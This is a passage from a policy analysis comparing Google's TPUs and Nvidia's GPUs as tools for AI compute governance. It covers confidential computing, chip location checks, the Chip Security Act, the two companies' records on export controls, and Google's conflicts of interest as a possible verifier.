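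If Google can get around the protection, a government might be able to order it to do so. That would preserve a way to investigate but weaken the promise to customers. Anderson and colleagues consider the problem unavoidable, because whoever designs a chip could always build in a hidden way to copy data. Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout would avoid it, but current methods can handle only simple tasks, and running an AI model this way takes millions to billions of times more computation than running it on unencrypted data. The same reasoning applies to TPU 8tx and Nvidia's chips, so customers and inspectors have to trust the designer of either.

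Google's most open confidential service for AI may be one that uses Nvidia's chips. Lugani and Narjala describe how Google hosts Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Intel processors and Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. The host computers run open-source software so that outsiders can examine it. Lugani and Narjala don't mention any TPUs in that system, although Apple's Siri reportedly also uses Gemini models on TPUs.

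TPU 8tx is not yet on sale. *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google announced it without a price, release date or list of regions. According to TechRadar, Google's documentation still stated in mid-November that customers could not attach TPUs to its confidential machines.

### When the customer holds the chip

In Google's data centers, hardware security works alongside guards, cameras and metal detectors. A TPU in a customer's building has only the physical protection that the customer or its host provides. A customer that wants to cheat has unlimited time to try to extract the chip's key. Extracting one key would compromise only that chip, but a flaw shared by all chips of the same design could compromise them all.

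The owner can also refuse to take part by unplugging the chip, blocking its messages or declining to install the software. A machine in Google's data centers that fails its startup check can't join the network that runs Google's services, but in a customer's data center, a failed check has only the consequences set by law, the contract or the customer's own policy.

Google could impose some consequences itself. For example, its contracts could promise software updates only for TPUs that regularly prove their identity and location. A customer whose TPUs didn't do this could keep using the old software for a while, but would fall behind.

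Hiding work from a data center's operator through confidential computing can help protect powerful models from theft, which is one goal of compute governance. Selected customers will be able to put TPU 8tx in their own data centers, and Lohmeyer argues that the design makes it harder for the people who run a third-party site to reach the data. For example, it could reduce the risk that a Fluidstack employee would steal Anthropic's models from machines that Fluidstack maintains.

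Customers use attestation to check that the operator can't see their data, whereas a regulator would use it to check the customer. The customer normally decides what runs inside the enclave and who receives the attestation reports, so a regulator would need a law or contract that requires the customer to share them.

### Building and auditing everything twice

A second design does not double all of the work.

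| Part of the system | Shared between TPUs and Nvidia chips? |
|---|---|
| Timing servers for location checks | Yes |
| Inspections, serial-number lists and interviews | Mostly |
| Security of the host processor | Where both use the same host |
| Security circuitry inside the accelerator | Partly, if both companies use an open design |
| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | No |
| Models of how much power a job should use | No |
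| Comparison of the finished chip with its design | No |

Google's TPU 8tx and its confidential machines with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 chips both use fifth-generation AMD Epyc host processors and AMD's memory encryption. An auditor could examine much of that shared technology once for both. But a serious flaw in it would also weaken both, so the two systems would not be independent safeguards.

The audit of Private AI Compute gives an idea of the effort involved. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on it in 2025, including 15 on writing the public summary. They did not examine AMD's platform or the software behind one of the two encryption protocols, and they relied on Google to demonstrate some internal systems over a shared screen. A regulator would want a deeper examination, especially of the TPU itself.

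Even a much larger audit would cost little compared with the chips. At an assumed $3,000 per person-day, 100 person-days would cost $300,000. An audit ten times as large would cost $3 million, or 0.03 percent of the estimated $10 billion that Anthropic is paying for 400,000 TPUs. Developing a new security feature would cost more, but the cost would be spread over many chips. If it cost $100 million for TPUs alone, that would be $50 per chip across 2 million chips, compared with an estimated $12,000 for an Ironwood.

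Time and expertise are scarcer. Few people can evaluate the security of an AI accelerator, and they need the designer's cooperation to do it well. They would also have to keep up with new products. Google introduced four TPU systems in 2026, but these use only two chip designs, so auditors could reuse some of their work. BIS has little capacity to do such audits itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors, which it does not yet do.

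Officials could limit the duplication by specifying what a chip must prove and letting each company decide how to prove it. A rule might require every accelerator to sign a reply to a timing server within a set number of milliseconds. Google and Nvidia could meet it with different circuits, and the same servers could check both. Testers would still have to attack each design separately to find out whether its signing key is safe.

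## The record of conduct: what Nvidia and Google have done when governments asked

Even a rule that Google and Nvidia could both meet would need help from their engineers, and often the companies' political support. The fourth claimed advantage of TPUs is that officials who meet resistance at one company can turn to the other. Nvidia has resisted several government requests since 2025, but Google had only a small part in them.

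### Nvidia's stance on exports

Nvidia has usually opposed limits on where it can sell. When the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called it "misguided" and said it threatened innovation and economic growth worldwide. After BIS required a license for the H20, a chip made for China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold chips and supply contracts. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly argued that the controls had failed because they encouraged Chinese competitors. He met President Trump in July 2025, and the administration then promised to license the H20.

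Huang still makes a version of this argument. In his written Senate testimony of December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. A Chinese company that buys from Huawei is indeed beyond the reach of US export rules. But Nvidia would have a commercial reason to make the argument whether or not it was true.

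Other suppliers have sometimes disagreed with Nvidia. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed the bill. Microsoft and Amazon both buy many Nvidia chips and also design their own, so they stood to gain from better access. Google was not among the companies reported to support the bill, which Congress left out of that year's defense legislation.

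Nvidia's account of smuggling has changed more than its views on trade. In May 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he told senators under oath on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. That could be true even if Nvidia had overlooked obvious warning signs, because it covers only what Nvidia believed.

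### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require that advanced chips have "chip security mechanisms" before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill covers the chips and computers in export-control entries 3A090 and 4A090, and that exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. TPUs since v4 fall under 3A090, so the bill would apply to Google's exports as well as Nvidia's. The Commerce Department would also have to study further security mechanisms, according to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025).

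Under the bill, facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip itself could establish a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. A company could meet the weakest version of this requirement with paperwork, while the strongest would require each chip to signal its location when it comes online.

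In mid-November 2026, the bill had not become law. Senators were considering adding it and two other chip security bills to the annual defense bill.

Nvidia has publicly objected that such features could weaken its products. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Days later Nvidia published a statement with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The US and Chinese governments were making opposite demands, since a feature that reassured Washington would have alarmed Chinese buyers. Google sells no TPUs in China, so it has less to lose by accepting a location check.

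Supporters reply that the bill does not require what Nvidia fears. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet by an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. The clause addresses remote shutdown, but not the risk that any new software that reports on a chip could contain flaws.

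The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also argues that a chip's location is hard to interpret. A chip in Singapore could belong to Google's cloud, or to a shell company training a model for a Chinese developer. This is a good reason not to treat location as proof of lawful use, but a weaker reason to do without location data, because if a chip that Nvidia sold to Singapore is later located in Shanghai, that needs no further interpretation.

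### Could Nvidia have done it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's own representatives saying in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster wants the bill to pass, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

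Other evidence supports him. FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, also by a supporter of the bill, describes a location check for Nvidia's H100 that a few generalist software engineers built in several weeks with readily available software. Servers to time the replies would cost little. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The H100 demonstration used servers that Google's cloud rents to anyone.

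Nvidia had also announced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A small group of outsiders and Nvidia's own engineers showed that a location check can work. One argument for a second vendor had been that a working check on a TPU would provide this proof, making it harder for Nvidia to call the idea impossible.

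### From optional to required

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) notes that this had previously been optional. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, and backed legislation to give the new limits on remote access a firmer legal basis.

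This is a real concession, but it has large gaps. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, about a fifth of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025. The announced requirement does not cover American neoclouds with sites abroad or foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

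The timing suggests Nvidia was responding to political pressure. The announcement came two weeks after BIS published its rule on remote access, one day before House members questioned Huang for more than 11 hours, and three days before the Senate hearing. Competition from Google may have mattered too, but nothing in Nvidia's announcement or Huang's testimony suggests it did.

### Conditions on renting to Chinese companies

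Nvidia had earlier said it would not supply customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Nscale earned nearly three quarters of its 2025 revenue from a ByteDance subsidiary, so it would have exceeded that limit if its GPUs were split the same way as its revenue.

A percentage limit lets the largest companies rent out the most chips. A neocloud with 10,000 H100s in one data center could rent 5,000 of them to Chinese companies and still comply with Nvidia's condition. Those 5,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 79 million, more than six times the limit that BIS later set. For a neocloud with fewer than about 1,500 H100s, Nvidia's condition was stricter than the BIS limit.

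Companies that sell Nvidia's chips have since gone further, according to a CNBC report based on two anonymous sources and relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The report says these sellers now refuse to supply a neocloud if it will rent any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies. They probably do so because a seller that gets a customer's plans wrong could be breaking the law, and refusing everyone with Chinese tenants is easier than measuring each one's computing power.

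Nvidia also wants to know more about its customers' customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that neoclouds must submit a list of their customers, and what each one needs, before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia can take back an allocation if the data center falls behind schedule, so the policy probably also puts scarce chips where they will earn money soonest. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a similar report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners.

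These conditions suggest that a chip seller can influence what happens after delivery. While chips are scarce, a neocloud that wants the next shipment has reason to obey them. Nvidia's influence would weaken if supply caught up with demand, or if the neocloud could get enough TPUs instead.

Stan reports that since the BIS rule took effect, sellers have offered thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips for resale, many of them originally meant for data centers that serve Chinese companies. Rental prices for the B300 fell about 7 percent in a month as Asian data centers looked for American tenants.

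### A divided government

Nvidia was one obstacle to tighter rules, and the Commerce Department was reportedly another. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays an Axios report that the department delayed action on remote access for a year, although the Treasury was pressing for it and Trump had approved it three times. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly feared a clash with China. More cooperation from Google would not have settled this disagreement within the administration.

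The administration also got involved in choosing Nvidia's chief executive. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He denies giving her confidential information. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the board to find a new chief executive, but Trump called for Huang's return, and the board reinstated him on November 23. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, Associated Press, 2026).

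Huang's return left Nvidia's policies broadly in place. The White House evidently had great influence over Nvidia and used it to restore an executive whom Trump favored, which suggests that the government does not simply depend on the company. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance.

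The value of a location check depends on what the government wants from it. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher quoted in Transformer, argues that such checks make sense only if Washington cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it may soon stop caring. A second vendor can give officials another way to enforce a policy, but the government still has to decide what that policy is.

### Google's positions and incentives

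Google also objected to the AI Diffusion Rule. In its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, it supported "balanced" export controls but argued that the Biden administration's rules placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers." Google objected even though it had more reason than Nvidia to accept the rule, which would have favored large American cloud companies over foreign buyers of chips.

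Google's position on the Chip Security Act is unclear. Lobbying disclosures are of limited help because US law requires companies to name the bills they lobby on, but not to say which side they took. It is also unclear whether Google has promised to keep the TPUs it sells abroad at agreed sites, or has set a limit like Nvidia's on rentals to Chinese companies.

Google has no TPU sales in China to protect, so a ban on selling chips there hurts Nvidia far more. But Google does business with Chinese companies outside China, including selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A broad rule on remote access could therefore cost Google more than a rule on chip sales would.

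Selling TPUs makes Google's interests more like Nvidia's. If Google wins over neoclouds in Europe and Asia, every new license requirement will delay some of its revenue. Foreign customers may also worry that a chip that sends reports to an American company could give the US government power over them.

Google is also a large customer of Nvidia. Nvidia's chips made up about a fifth of Google's computing power at the end of 2025, and many of Google's cloud customers want to rent them. As long as chips are scarce and Nvidia decides who gets them, Google has a reason not to campaign openly for rules that Nvidia opposes.

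### Has one vendor supplied what the other refused?

No known case fits that description. On the main requests, the companies' conduct compares as follows.

| What officials wanted | Nvidia | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the AI Diffusion Rule | Opposed it | Criticized it |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Lobbied for looser limits | Had no TPU sales there to give up |
| Location checks on exported chips | Resisted them in 2025, then in November 2026 required its own software for some customers | No publicly known check on the TPUs it sells |
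| Fewer rentals to Chinese companies | Set a limit of one half; its sellers now reportedly allow none | Offered them Nvidia chips abroad in 2024; current terms for TPUs are unclear |

Location checks come closest to a test, because the government wanted them and Nvidia resisted. Nvidia eventually supplied the software under pressure from Congress and the administration. On both location checks and rentals, Nvidia has made more specific public commitments than Google, even though regulators hoped to depend on Nvidia less. That may be partly because Nvidia has faced far more scrutiny. Google had few outside TPU sites to monitor before 2026, and it has had no TPU smuggling scandal to answer for.

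The new refusals could soon provide better evidence of a second vendor's effect than anything that has happened so far. Suppose a neocloud in the Netherlands rents 100 GPUs to a Chinese company, well below the BIS limit. Nvidia's sellers would reportedly turn the neocloud away, but no export rule would stop Google from selling it TPUs. If such neoclouds moved to TPUs, Google would be weakening Nvidia's condition, as in the worked example where buyers switch to escape a voluntary check. If Google also refused them, the condition would hold without a law.

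### The conflict of interest in relying on Google

Google designs TPUs, operates most of them, develops Gemini and owns part of Anthropic, one of its largest TPU customers. The stake was 14 percent, with no voting rights or board seat, according to court filings reported by The New York Times in March 2025. If governments relied on Google to check who uses advanced chips, they would give new powers to a company that competes with many of the users.

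Google can learn a good deal about a rival's plans from billing records alone. If a developer rented 100,000 Ironwoods for 60 days and ran them at 40 percent of their peak speed, Google could calculate that the developer had performed about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and so estimate the size of its training run months before the model's release. Google already has such records from its ordinary business, and rivals still rent from it, presumably because they consider their contracts good enough protection.

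A legal duty to verify how customers use computing power would go further. If it included the customer declarations that *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends, a company competing with Gemini would have to describe unreleased work to Google and could not negotiate an exemption. Google could also use a compliance concern as a pretext to delay a competitor's job, or be slower to question a company it has invested in.

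Nvidia has a milder form of the same conflict. It invests in many companies that buy its chips, as Huamani and Madhani note, and the customer lists that it now demands show which neoclouds are winning business. But Nvidia's main business is selling chips to AI developers, while Google competes with them directly for users.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to separate the people who check customers from those who build Gemini and sell cloud services. Banks use similar barriers to keep confidential client information from their traders. Britain went further with its telephone network. BT runs it through Openreach, a company with its own board and a duty to treat BT's competitors equally. A separate compliance unit at Google would be easier to create, but its staff would still answer to executives who also want Gemini to succeed.

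Outside auditors could check the unit's records to see who looked at a competitor's data and whether Google treated similar customers alike. But auditors usually find misuse after it has happened, and an audit cannot undo anything Google has learned about a rival's plans.

Giving Google less information would be safer. Developers could send their declarations directly to a government agency, while Google reported only the number of chips each customer used and for how long. The agency would compare the two, and Google would learn nothing beyond what it needs for billing. The agency would need technical staff, which BIS largely lacks.

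Legislators could also define Google's duties in law rather than let Google set the terms. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for example, forbids designated companies from using their business customers' private data to compete with them. A law on compute could add a duty to serve customers on equal terms and a right of appeal for anyone Google cuts off. The law would also have to cover Nvidia and other large providers, or customers could avoid it by switching.

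AI developers can keep much of their work hidden from Google by buying TPUs and running them outside Google's data centers, as Anthropic and Meta are doing. But this also removes the main reason for regulators to rely on Google.
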